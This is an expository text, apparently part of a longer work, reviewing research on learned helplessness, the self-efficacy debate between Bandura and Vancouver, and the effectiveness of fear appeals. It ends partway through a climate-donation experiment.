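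The study of new agents is stronger because the researchers measured explanatory style before the agents faced a year of rejections, so those rejections can't have caused the differences in style. Among the experienced agents, good sales might have produced the optimism. But the optimistic new agents may also have been more sociable or better at selling. An agent who left after six bad months may have made a sensible decision, especially if she found a job that suited her.

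An insurance agent can expect almost every call to fail and still have regular evidence that her work matters. Suppose one call in 50 leads to a sale. Her control over each possible sale is only two percentage points, but customers never buy from her without a call, so her first sale proves that calling works. Many other people who face long odds lack this evidence, because if effort raises their chance of success from 1% to 2%, they can't be sure that it caused any particular success.

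### Trying harder after losing control

In 1975, Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm combined research on helplessness with research on reactance, the urge to regain a lost freedom. They argued that people who expect to have control first respond to losing it by trying harder, and often by getting angry. After repeated failure, they conclude that they have no control and give up. Both reactions should be stronger when the outcome is more important.

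If a lift doesn't come when called, most people press the button again, several times and harder, before they take the stairs. Whether losing control appears to increase or reduce effort therefore depends on whether an observer watches only the first ten seconds or arrives after a minute.

Several of the helplessness experiments fit this account. Hiroto and Seligman found a clear effect on anagrams only after four unsolvable puzzles, but this came from a small repeat that added just one puzzle, so it is weak evidence for a turning point. The dogs that had learned to escape in the box presumably expected to have control, and they pressed the useless panels more than inexperienced dogs did. Hiroto also selected students who scored high or low on a locus of control questionnaire, which asks whether people think what happens to them depends on their own actions or on outside forces such as luck.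 Among students whose button didn't work, those who believed in their own influence pressed it a median of 21 times, compared with 5.5 times for those who believed in outside forces.

The extra effort did not stop the noise. Such effort may still help later, because someone who keeps testing a situation will notice if it changes. The students who believed in their own influence responded faster when they moved on to the knob, which could stop the noise. But they already differed from the others before the experiment began, so something other than their persistence may have helped them.

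If Wortman and Brehm were right, it is hard to predict from a single setback whether someone will quit. People could work harder after bad news and later give up, and both changes might be largest in those who care most about the outcome.

### Is the passivity learned at all?

Maier and Seligman, who founded the theory, later reversed its central claim. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they argue that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events, so an animal doesn't have to learn it. The animal instead learns that it has control, and this learning prevents the passivity.

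The three-group experiment can't show which account is right, because both predict that only the dogs without control will fail in the box. Under the old theory, dogs with useless panels learned that nothing worked, and the other dogs didn't. Under the new one, shock pushed both shocked groups towards passivity, but dogs with working panels learned something that protected them. Baratta and colleagues explain that the researchers originally looked for something that had gone wrong in the helpless group because it behaved differently from dogs that had never been shocked. The researchers didn't ask why the dogs with control had come through the shocks so well.

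The brain evidence that changed their minds comes mostly from rats in small boxes with a wheel. One rat can end a shock to its tail by turning the wheel. A second rat, paired with the first, receives identical shocks, but its wheel does nothing. A third rat gets no shocks.

A shock excites the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases serotonin in many parts of the brain. The serotonin increases fear in the amygdala and suppresses escape in another region, the periaqueductal gray. The signals that excite the cluster are equally strong whether or not a rat can stop the shock. But when a rat can stop the shock by turning a wheel, cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, also become active. They excite cells in the cluster that inhibit its serotonin cells, which then release less serotonin.

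Baratta and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tested the brake by silencing the prefrontal cortex in rats whose wheels could stop the shocks. These rats turned their wheels as well as any others but later behaved as if they had never had control. In another experiment, the researchers activated the prefrontal cortex in rats whose wheels did nothing, and these rats later escaped normally. Protection from helplessness therefore depended on activity in the prefrontal cortex during the shocks, which normally happens only when the rat has control. Activating the serotonin cells with a drug, without any shocks, was enough to produce the usual signs of helplessness.

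The circuit also explains why the passivity fades within two or three days in most experiments. This had puzzled researchers since the 1960s, because a general lesson about the world should last longer. After shocks the animal can't control, the serotonin cells become less able to inhibit their own activity and overreact to even mild events, but this wears off after a few days. Seligman and Maier found that five of six helpless dogs were still failing a week later, but those dogs had already failed once in the same box, so the box may have brought the reaction back.

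The protection from having control lasts much longer. Rats that could control shocks in adolescence did not show the usual effects when they received uncontrollable shocks 56 days later, in adulthood. Control over shocks also protected rats against the effects of being defeated by another rat a week later, in a different room on a different floor of the building. When several rats competed for a single warm spot on a cold floor, those that had controlled shocks a week earlier pushed back more and held the spot longer than rats that had never been shocked.

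Control seems to prevent only some of the effects of stress on behaviour, and to leave most of the stress itself in place. Rats release similar amounts of stress hormones whether or not they can stop the shocks, and both groups later show less interest in sugar water and in running on a wheel.

### Objections to the new account

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) argues that the brain evidence is too weak to rule out that helplessness is learned. A laboratory rat has spent its life in a cage, so it probably never expected to control anything, whereas human helplessness involves losing control that a person expected to have. The paper proposes an experiment in which animals have a long period of control, then a long period without it. Other animals would receive matched shocks or no shocks, to separate the effect of losing control from the effect of stress.

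The 1967 experiments are partly relevant to this proposal. Dogs that learned to escape in the box before losing control in the hammock kept trying, which suggests that earlier control protects animals rather than making a later loss of control worse for them. But those dogs had only ten trials with control and lost it in a different place, so they could have learned that the box was controllable and the hammock wasn't. Someone whose work in the same job stops making a difference can't draw that distinction.

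Older experiments also suggest that uncontrollable shocks do more than make animals passive. Maier and colleagues describe a task in which animals could escape a shock only by holding still. Animals that had earlier received shocks they couldn't control kept moving and failed to escape, even though a simple tendency to do nothing should have helped them. These animals had trouble learning what worked, although serotonin might account for this too, because the same cluster of cells sends it to a region involved in learning.

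Nearly all the early brain research used male rats. When researchers tested females, control did not protect them, even though they turned the wheel as well as males did. Baratta and colleagues trace the difference to two ways of learning an action. A rat can learn that turning the wheel ends the shock, or it can form a habit of turning the wheel whenever a shock begins. Only the first kind engages the protective circuit, and the females relied more on habit. Blocking certain dopamine receptors in the females' prefrontal cortex shifted them away from habit, and control then protected them too.

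If people are like rats in this respect, success at a task might not protect someone who does it out of habit. She would also have to notice that her actions were making the difference. Baratta and colleagues therefore suggest that therapy should aim to improve thinking more than habits, but they call the extrapolation from rats to people speculative and say they don't know whether the sex difference exists in humans.

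### From rats to people

The new theory, in which passivity follows *prolonged* bad events, fits some human experiments poorly. The rats received repeated painful shocks, but students in Philadelphia got worse at anagrams after a few painless card puzzles. The students reported frustration, but it's hard to believe that a few minutes of it set off an ancient defence against inescapable harm. Their doubts about their own ability seem a better explanation, as the experiment with depressed students suggests. Helplessness in animals and in people may therefore be different processes that produce similar results in a three-group experiment.

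Many psychologists still explain learned helplessness in people the original way. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* describes the usual theory, in which people stop coping actively because they perceive that their responses make no difference. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (2025), a review of animal and human research, also emphasizes perceived control. It proposes, as a hypothesis, that therapists might be able to teach people a sense of control by helping them connect their actions with results.

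It is also uncertain how long the effects last in people. Hiroto and Seligman noted that their students saw both tasks as parts of one experiment, and did not know whether any helplessness persisted outside the laboratory. A student might sensibly conclude that this particular experimenter sets impossible tasks, without losing confidence in her ability to do other things.

The largest gap is in how people come to believe they have no control. The dogs and rats learned this through dozens of shocks. Many people who expect failure have heard an argument or read a forecast, and may never have tried and failed themselves. Hiroto came closest to testing this, using a knob that could stop the tone for everyone. Before the task, he told half of the students in every group that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game he controlled.

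Students who thought it was a guessing game responded more slowly in the second half of the task. They also avoided the tone, by moving the knob during the warning light, on only 3.2 of the 18 trials, compared with 6.1 for those who thought skill mattered. A few sentences from an experimenter had made them less likely to prevent a bad event that they could have prevented. But they were not significantly more likely to fail to stop the tone once it had started.

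## Does confidence in one's ability raise effort or lower it?

Hiroto's students did less to prevent a loud tone when they thought stopping it was guesswork. But people who think a result depends on skill can still doubt that they have it. Bandura's theory of self-efficacy predicts that this doubt will make them avoid the task, put less effort into it and give up sooner. Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, has argued since 2001 that doubt can also make people work harder, because they think they need to.

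### Where confidence comes from

Bandura described four kinds of evidence people use to judge what they can do. The most powerful is their own record. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, especially if the failures come early. After many successes, an occasional failure does little harm, and a failure that a person later overcomes by sustained effort can make her more persistent.

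A person gains more confidence from a success if she credits her own skill than if she credits luck or help. She learns nothing new about herself from an easy task. Bandura also expected that someone who has setbacks but sees herself improving would gain more confidence than someone who keeps succeeding but has stopped improving.

People also learn from watching others. Bandura cited research in which people with phobias benefited more from seeing someone struggle and eventually cope than from seeing an expert do the same task easily. It also helped if the person they watched resembled them and clearly succeeded. But confidence gained only by watching tends to be weaker, because the observer has to assume that what worked for someone else will work for her.

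Persuading someone that she can succeed is easier than arranging for her to succeed, but it is less dependable. Someone with a long history of failure may believe a friend who says she can cope, but only until her next failure. Encouragement seems to work better with practical help that makes success likely. Bandura warned that encouragement without such help will probably lead to failures that discredit the persuader and leave the person more doubtful than before.

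The last kind of evidence people use to judge their ability is the state of their body. A speaker who notices her heart racing may conclude that she isn't up to giving the talk, and frightening thoughts about failing can then make her heart race more. Researchers have tried to break this cycle by giving people with phobias false readings that showed they were calm. The better studies found that this had little or no effect on how fearfully people behaved.

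Therapists had more success when they had clients do the thing they feared than when clients watched others do it or imagined the situation. The therapists demonstrated it first, divided it into small steps, did it alongside the client, and then gradually withdrew their help. Bandura thought this showed why experience of success matters so much, though he acknowledged that better results from one treatment don't prove that self-efficacy is what changed.

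In Bandura's theory, self-efficacy affects which tasks people choose, how hard they try and how long they persist when things go badly. It can also sustain itself. Someone who stays in a frightening but fairly safe situation will discover that she can manage, while someone who leaves early never gets the evidence that would correct her doubts. Bandura limited these claims to people who have the necessary skills and some incentive to act.

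### What the correlations show

In 1991, Karen Multon, Steven Brown and Robert Lent combined 36 studies of students. Self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability, had an average correlation of 0.38 with academic performance and 0.34 with persistence. In *Self-efficacy and work-related performance* (1998), Stajkovic and Luthans combined 114 studies of 21,616 people and also found an average correlation of 0.38 with work performance. The results varied considerably from study to study.

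A correlation of 0.38 is large on Funder and Ozer's scale. If researchers split people at the median on both measures, about 62% of the more confident half would also be in the better-performing half. The link with persistence also holds for real decisions about whether to continue. Robbins et al. (2004) estimated that students' academic self-efficacy correlated at 0.36 with staying in college and at 0.50 with grades.

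These figures come from comparing different people, and able people have good reason to be confident. Another meta-analysis, *Self-efficacy and work-related performance* (Judge, Jackson and colleagues, 2007), found that self-efficacy added relatively little to predictions of performance overall once researchers accounted for personality, intelligence and experience. It still predicted performance in simple jobs, but not in moderately or highly complex ones. A manager who hires confident people may therefore get better work even if their confidence didn't cause it.

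### A game in which confidence backfires

To separate confidence from ability, Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001) compared people with themselves. In *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, they had undergraduates play repeated games of Mastermind and rate their self-efficacy between games. In Mastermind, the computer hides a pattern of colours, and the player uses feedback on each guess to work it out. The same method works in every game, even though the pattern changes.

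Players who were more confident on average also played better on average, with a correlation of 0.54. But when a player was more confident than usual, she tended to play worse in her next game. The pattern appeared in groups of 56 and 185 students.

Vancouver's explanation comes from William Powers's control theory, which treats a person somewhat like a thermostat. A thermostat keeps the heater on until the room reaches the set temperature, and people likewise keep working until they reach their goal. Confidence makes the goal seem closer, so they work less. In Mastermind, a confident player may think she has considered the feedback carefully enough and make a guess that her earlier results already ruled out.

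Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, tested whether confidence causes the decline. In one study they raised some players' confidence, and those players did worse in the next game. This result is harder to explain by differences in ability. In the other study they counted logical errors, which became more likely when players were overconfident.

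The same reasoning applies to studying. Suppose a student wants 80 marks in an exam, and each hour of study adds four. She estimates what she would score if she took it today and plans just enough hours to make up the difference.

| Score she thinks she would get today | Hours she plans | Exam result if she is right | Exam result if she would really get 60 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 8 | 80 | 92 |
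| 60 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| 72 | 2 | 80 | 68 |

The student studies less when she feels better prepared. This lowers her mark only if she is overconfident. If she really would get 72 today, two hours are enough, and she can spend the other three on another course. Underestimating herself is also a problem. If she thinks she would get 48, she may study three hours more than she needs to. If she has only six hours free, she may decide she can't reach 80 and aim lower.

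Vancouver and Kendall (2006) studied this kind of planning in a real course in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*. They asked students, usually two days before an exam, what grade they would get if they took it immediately and how long they intended to study. Students planned to study less when they felt better prepared than usual.

The effect on grades was much less certain. The original analysis found a small negative effect with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. In *Response to Bandura*, Vancouver repeated the analysis with newer software and got the same estimated effect, but with a p-value of 0.051. He wrote that he had never expected an effect on grades, because it would require students to misjudge their readiness badly and rely heavily on that judgment. He had tested for it only because a reviewer asked.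 The effect on planned study time remained negative in the new analysis.

### Bandura's reply

Bandura and the goal-setting researcher Edwin Locke responded in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). They cited nine meta-analyses in which self-efficacy was correlated with better performance, and argued that this evidence contradicted Vancouver's. But most of the evidence they cited compared different people, and Vancouver had also found that people with higher self-efficacy tended to perform better, so more such comparisons couldn't settle the dispute.

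Bandura and Locke's theoretical objection is stronger. People, unlike thermostats, can raise their own goals. If the student who thinks she would get 72 decides to aim for 96, she needs six hours, one more than she would have planned when she thought she was at 60 and wanted 80. Bandura and Locke held that people set themselves harder goals like this and then work to reach them. Vancouver doesn't deny that they do, but his claim is about what confidence does once the goal is fixed. In his own experiment, players with higher self-efficacy were more willing to accept a difficult goal, and a harder goal improved their performance.

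Bandura also thought Mastermind was a poor test. In 2012, he published a table of methodological faults in Vancouver's studies and described the game as guessing, with no connection between rounds. Vancouver replied that some people were consistently better at it, which couldn't happen if the game were pure luck. He had left out only the games that players solved on their first guess. But he agreed that researchers still need to test whether his results apply to tasks where each performance builds on the last.

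The two sides disagree less about preparation. According to Wood's *An Examination of the Relationships Among Preparatory Efficacy, Practice Effort, and Performance* (2011), Bandura predicted in 1997 that lower self-efficacy could help an athlete preparing for a competition, because self-doubt gives her a reason to practise harder. This prediction is much like Vancouver's account of the student. It also resembles defensive pessimism, since Maya, the anxious speaker, rehearses because she doubts the talk will go well.

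Bandura expected self-doubt to do harm during a performance. In *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (Bandura, 1982), he wrote that people who doubt themselves dwell on their failings and exaggerate the difficulties ahead, which distracts them from the task, while confident people attend to the task and try harder when they meet obstacles. The defensive pessimists in Seery and colleagues' word test don't fit this account neatly, since imagining mishaps seemed to make them more careful, but the test included very few of them.

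The effect of doubt on effort also depends on what a person doubts. Vancouver and Kendall asked students how prepared they were at that moment. A student can think she would fail today and still be sure she can learn the material by Friday, and that combination gives her the best reason to study. If she thinks she can't learn it at all, Bandura's theory and Vancouver's both suggest she may give up. So the finding that students studied more when they felt less prepared doesn't show that people work harder when they think they lack ability.

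### Does confidence follow success or cause it?

Following people over time doesn't by itself show what confidence causes. If a trainee practises every day and her scores and confidence both rise, the two will be strongly correlated even if practice produces all the improvement. A better test is whether she scores above her usual trend after her confidence has been above its own trend.

Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain*, applied this test to the available studies. The average correlation between a person's self-efficacy and her later performance was 0.23. After they adjusted for steady trends, it fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. With the same adjustment, the correlation between past performance and later self-efficacy fell only from 0.40 to 0.30. They concluded that self-efficacy is mainly a product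 of past performance rather than a driver of future performance.

Other researchers found the same asymmetry in students' exams and a computerized learning task (*Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation*, 2006). People who did well became more confident, but greater confidence didn't lead to better results.

Adjusting for trends could hide a real effect, however. If confidence helped the trainee practise every day, it contributed to her steady improvement, and the adjustment removes that contribution. Bandura similarly objected to adjusting for past performance, which he thinks already reflects self-efficacy. Vancouver accepted that Bandura could be right, but thought actual ability was more likely to explain past performance.

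Random assignment avoids much of this problem. In Tenney and colleagues' Waldo experiment, people who were encouraged searched longer but did not get clearly better results. This is compatible with Sitzmann and Yeo's near-zero average, which concerns performance rather than how hard or how long people tried.

Sitzmann and Yeo's conclusion has not settled how psychologists describe self-efficacy. In *Self-efficacy and nontask performance at work*, a 2025 meta-analysis of helpful and harmful behaviour in organizations, Fida, Marzocchi and colleagues cite them among earlier work showing that self-efficacy plays a positive role in job performance. That description fits Sitzmann and Yeo's unadjusted correlation much better than their adjusted one.

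### When confidence helps and when it hurts

Studies can find effects in opposite directions even when the average effect is near zero. Beattie, Woodman and colleagues (2015) report in *The role of performance feedback on the self-efficacy performance relationship* that about a third of the 38 studies in Sitzmann and Yeo's review found a positive effect of self-efficacy on performance, a third found a negative effect, and a third found no effect.

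Some of the negative results could be a statistical artefact. Suppose a player's ten results are pure luck, and her confidence simply follows her latest result. If one game is above her average for the ten, the other nine must average below it. Comparing her with her own average would then produce an expected correlation of about −0.11 between her confidence and her next result, even if confidence had no effect. This artefact can't explain the results of an experiment that raises confidence at random, or why the direction of the effect seems to depend on the situation.

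Whether confidence raises or lowers effort depends partly on the previous result. Beattie and colleagues describe a 2009 Mastermind study by Aaron Schmidt and Richard DeShon, in which higher self-efficacy led to better performance after a poor game but worse performance after a good one. People may need confidence to keep trying after a failure, but may treat it as a reason to relax after a success.

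Confidence also seems to be harmful when feedback is unclear. In *The Moderating Effects of Performance Ambiguity*, Schmidt and DeShon (2010) asked people to find as many solutions to an anagram as they could, and told only some of them how many there were. Higher self-efficacy led to better performance among those who knew the number and worse performance among those who didn't. A person who has found six words and knows there are 20 can see that she is far from finished, but a confident person who doesn't know the total may think she has found most of them and stop.

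Beattie and colleagues tested feedback with 87 people in a driving simulator. Before each two-lap trial, drivers said what time they thought they could achieve. One group saw only their latest time, and the other also saw their best practice time. Drivers in the group with more feedback went faster when they had predicted a faster time. The group with less feedback showed no significant relationship between predicted and actual times, so the experiment doesn't show that poor feedback made confidence harmful. Familiarity with the track might explain the difference between the groups, because the group with more feedback had practised on the track they later raced on, while the other group had practised on a simpler one.

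Some of the reduction in effort is sensible. Beck and Schmidt (2015), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, found that confident people spent less time on the work in a mathematics test, most clearly when time was short. With little time available, people who spent a moderate amount on each part did best overall, because extra minutes on one problem would have gained more elsewhere. When Beck and Schmidt changed people's confidence experimentally, people again used it to decide how to divide their time.

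Lower effort on one task isn't necessarily lower effort overall. A researcher who feels sure of her statistics may spend less time checking them and more time on a part of the project she finds difficult. This benefits the project if her confidence is justified, but otherwise she has neglected the part that needed her attention.

Beck and Schmidt also describe an experiment in which confidence raised effort in one way and lowered it in another. In 2008, Vancouver and two colleagues had people use a mouse to "nail" moving squares on a screen. Before each square appeared, players learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. They were more likely to skip the small squares, which they doubted they could hit, but when they attempted one, they allowed themselves more time than for a large square.

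Brehm's theory predicts the same pattern, in which self-doubt makes people less likely to begin, but those who do begin may try harder. The experiment can't show how much of this pattern comes from confidence alone, because smaller squares do take longer to hit. The players were also choosing among quick, repeated attempts, so they could learn how much time to spend. Someone deciding whether to spend five years on a difficult problem doesn't have hundreds of earlier attempts to learn from.

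### Confidence in a group

Few people could complete a large research project alone, so they also have to judge what their group can do. *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (Bandura, 2018) distinguishes acting alone, having others act on one's behalf, and acting together. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can do what it sets out to do. A footballer may be sure of her own skill but think her team can't defend, or she may trust her team but doubt that she deserves a place in it. Participative efficacy is a separate belief, that her own contribution makes a difference.

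Groups with higher collective efficacy tend to perform better. In 2009, Alexander Stajkovic, Dongseop Lee and Anthony Nyberg combined nearly 100 studies of about 6,000 groups and found an average correlation of about 0.35. The correlation between self-efficacy and individual performance is similar, and in both cases ability may explain both the confidence and the performance. A team that has won its last ten matches has good reason to be confident, but it may win the next because of its skill rather than its confidence.

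Self-confidence also seems to affect how people feel about their group. Berth (2010) surveyed 174 members of 42 work teams in western Canada, along with their supervisors. Members with higher self-efficacy were more effective individually and had more positive attitudes towards their teams. But people may like their teams better because they do well at work, and a single survey can't show which came first.

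Vancouver's reasoning suggests that collective confidence could reduce effort too. If a group thinks it has nearly solved a problem, its members may stop checking for mistakes. Each member may also relax because she thinks the others will succeed without her. A group that doubts itself might work harder to prepare, or its best members might leave for a group with better prospects. A correlation across groups can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to follow the same groups through repeated tasks or raise confidence in randomly chosen groups, and in either case measure each member's effort separately from the group's result.

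## Do frightening messages lead to action or avoidance?

Health campaigns, politicians and advertisers often try to make people act by warning them of something terrible. Psychologists call these warnings fear appeals and have argued for about 70 years over whether they work. Practitioners disagree too. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they are ineffective.

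A fear appeal makes a bad outcome seem more likely or more serious. Experiments on fear appeals therefore come close to assigning pessimism at random, and some also vary whether people hear that they can do something about the outcome.

### Judging the threat, then the remedy

Aristotle thought fear could move people to act even against distant dangers. Palosaari, Herne and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation*, note that he made exceptions for people who think nothing bad can happen to them and people who think nothing can be done.

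Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, makes similar predictions. A person who receives a warning first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If she thinks it is trivial or remote, she ignores it. If it seems serious and likely to affect her, she becomes frightened and considers whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out.

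Suppose Anna receives a leaflet saying that the river near her house will probably flood, and that she should buy flood barriers.

| | She thinks barriers would protect the house | She thinks nothing would protect it |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks a serious flood is likely | She buys barriers | She throws the leaflet away and avoids the weather forecast |
| She thinks a flood is unlikely or would do little damage | She does nothing | She does nothing |

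Witte calls buying the barriers danger control, because it deals with the flood, and throwing away the leaflet fear control, because it deals only with Anna's feelings. She might also control her fear by deciding that forecasters always exaggerate, or by getting angry with the council for trying to scare her. A more frightening leaflet should make her more likely to buy barriers if she trusts them to work, and more determined to avoid the subject if she doesn't.

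The model is hard to test because someone who is controlling her fear may look cheerful. If Anna convinces herself that there will be no flood, she will tell a researcher that she isn't worried, and so will someone who never believed the leaflet.

Other theories make different predictions. In the 1950s, Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and others proposed that moderately frightening messages work best, because people stop listening to very frightening ones. According to the more recent stage model, frightened people want to be safe, so they are inclined to believe that a recommended action will help. Anna might then buy barriers that she would have thought useless before she read the leaflet. Witte's model and the stage model therefore give different predictions for people who have only a little faith in the remedy, including many who expect to fail.

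### Do threat and efficacy need each other?

An experimenter needs four groups to test Witte's model. Suppose 100 households receive an ordinary leaflet, 100 a frightening one, 100 one explaining that barriers work, and 100 a frightening one that also explains that barriers work. The table shows how many households might buy barriers under two assumptions.

| Leaflet | Threat and efficacy each help separately | Each helps only with the other |
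|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 20 |
| Frightening | 26 | 20 |
| Explains that barriers work | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 36 | 36 |

An experimenter who compared only the first and last groups would find 16 extra buyers in either case. In Witte's model, the frightening leaflet could even result in fewer than 20 buyers if it made people avoid the subject.

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages produced the most behaviour change, while those with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. The first finding fits both columns, since the last group does best in each. The second finding supports Witte's account of fear control more directly, but people can be defensive and still act. For example, Anna might complain about the leaflet and then buy the barriers.

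In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, as in the four groups above, and measured behaviour; only six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and his co-authors concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only after a pilot study shows that their campaign raises efficacy.

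These figures don't show what fear does when people see no remedy. People who received both messages did better than those who received only one, by 0.31 when that was the efficacy message and by 0.71 when it was the threat. So the efficacy message alone must have worked better than the threat alone, by roughly 0.40. Either efficacy helped a little without threat, or threat did some harm without efficacy, but six studies were too few to detect which.

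### The largest review

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They compared the most frightening message in each study with the least frightening alternative, which could be no message at all. People who received the more frightening message moved further towards what it recommended. The average d was 0.29, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14, which is the same as Funder and Ozer's figure for ibuprofen and pain relief.

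Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. Tannenbaum and her colleagues therefore rejected the idea that fear appeals backfire unless they offer a remedy. But this difference doesn't show that fear works better when people have a remedy, because where the comparison group received no message, the 0.43 includes any effect the efficacy statement had by itself, as in the comparison between the first and last groups of households.

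The effect was also about twice as large for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), as for repeated actions, such as exercising (0.21). If the type of action caused this difference, frightening messages are better at getting people to act than at keeping them going. Other differences between the studies could also explain it, since nobody randomly assigned messages to recommend one type of action or the other.

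Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably did harm. One average fell below zero, at −0.11, for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that made them feel good about themselves, such as tanning. That estimate came from 18 samples, and its margin of error ran from −0.41 to 0.18. The effects also varied greatly from study to study, so some messages may have done harm even where the average effect was a small benefit.

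In the 21 samples that received messages at three or more levels of fear, the most frightening message worked about as well as the moderate one (d = −0.05), though the true difference could be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, making a message more frightening does not make it more effective. That would contradict the 1950s theory that too much fear makes a message less effective.

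Messages that emphasized both how serious a danger was and how likely it was to affect the reader changed behaviour (margin of error 0.24 to 0.63). Messages that emphasized only seriousness strengthened people's intentions but may not have changed their behaviour (−0.08 to 0.42). People may therefore plan to act on a serious danger but not follow through unless they think it will affect them.

### Why the reviews disagree

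Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, while Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If a message about smoking changed attitudes by 0.5, intentions by 0.3 and behaviour by 0.1, averaging all three would give an effect of 0.3, while counting only behaviour would give 0.1. Tannenbaum and colleagues defended averaging because the three measures rose and fell together in the 17 samples that had all of them, although measures that do so can still differ in size. They also analysed each outcome separately and considered the results consistent with the combined ones.

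Fear control could widen the gap between intentions and behaviour. Someone who doubts that she can quit smoking may calm herself by promising to quit. A researcher who asks about her intentions would count the message as a success, although in Witte's terms the smoker is only controlling her fear.

Peters and colleagues suspected that journals mostly publish experiments on people who begin with little fear and plenty of confidence in the remedy, because fear appeals work best on them. If so, a large review of published experiments would make fear appeals look more reliable than they are. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for signs of publication bias in the pattern of effect sizes and found none.

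The strict rule also has problems. A "low-efficacy" message in one experiment may leave people as confident as a "high-efficacy" message does in another, because there is no absolute scale for fear or efficacy. Selective publication can also distort six studies as easily as 248 samples. Palosaari and colleagues therefore think this distortion is likely to be avoided only in registered reports, where a journal accepts a study's plan before its results are known.

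In 2018, Peters and colleagues went further and argued that no convincing experiment showed fear appeals changing behaviour in people with low self-efficacy, giving smokers as an example. Their paper drew at least seven published replies. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, maintained that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, agreed that experiments have advantages but disputed what should count as evidence.

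Reviews of single topics give some support to the sceptics. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined the results of 13 experiments involving 3,044 people. The messages frightened people a great deal (r = 0.64) but had almost no effect on how they drove in laboratory tests (r = 0.03). *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than those who saw one without the fear appeal.

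### Saying that the remedy works

Unlike most reviews, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separates statements that the recommended action works (response efficacy) from statements that the reader can do it (self-efficacy). Across 158 comparisons, the average effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.31.

Fear appeals worked better when they stated that the remedy was effective (0.35) than when they didn't (0.18). Stating that people were able to use the remedy made no detectable difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). This is surprising, because Maddux and Rogers found that smokers intended more strongly to quit when they felt able to, and Witte's model requires both beliefs.

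But in 37 of the 44 comparisons that included encouragement about the reader's ability, the message also included a claim that the remedy worked, so their effects are hard to separate. Only one of the 84 papers varied them independently. As Bandura warned, telling people they can do something may also not convince them, so these results don't show that self-efficacy is unimportant.

Bigsby and Albarracín also examined 19 comparisons in which everyone received a frightening message but only some heard that they could do something effective about the threat. Adding this information had a large effect (d = 0.79). Messages that only described an effective remedy did about as well (0.73) as those that also encouraged people to believe they could carry it out (0.81).

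In the main analysis, even messages that cast doubt on the remedy moved people slightly towards the recommendation (0.23 across 17 comparisons). One such message warned that people can become infected with HIV even when they use a condom. The result fits the stage model better than Witte's, but most readers probably knew that condoms greatly reduce the risk of infection. Few studies have tried to persuade people that a remedy is useless, since it may be unethical to discourage them from protecting themselves.

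This review adds little independent support for the earlier one. Only 15 of its 158 comparisons were new, and Dolores Albarracín co-wrote both reviews and the reply to Peters and his co-authors.

Both reviews also compare different people rather than following one person as her fear rises. Bigsby and Albarracín cite recent research that tracked fear and persuasion within the same person and found a curved relationship, whereas comparisons between people usually suggest a straight line. There were too few within-person studies to combine, so the 1950s theory may still be right about changes within one person.

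### Frightening people about the climate

Anna can buy her own barriers, but nobody can stop climate change alone. One person's emissions barely affect the global total, though a whole country's can matter a great deal. Someone may therefore have low participative efficacy, meaning she doubts that her own part in collective action matters even though she believes the action would work.

Fear appeals about environmental and social problems have had much weaker effects than those about health. In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, their average effect was 0.06 across 11 comparisons, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. This might be because environmental and social problems are collective, but the topics differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

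Palosaari and colleagues tested fear appeals about climate change in a registered report with 1,517 people in the United States. Participants saw four pictures related to climate change, either all frightening or all neutral. Those who saw the frightening pictures wrote about the climate risk that threatened them most, and the others wrote about the climate topic they knew best. Half of each group also read that donating about $2 to the Coalition for Rainforest Nations would offset a typical American's emissions for a year. Everyone then divided $2 between themselves and the coalition.

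| Pictures and writing | Average donation without efficacy text | Average donation with efficacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $1.20 | $1.23 |
| Frightening | $1.21 | $1.28 |

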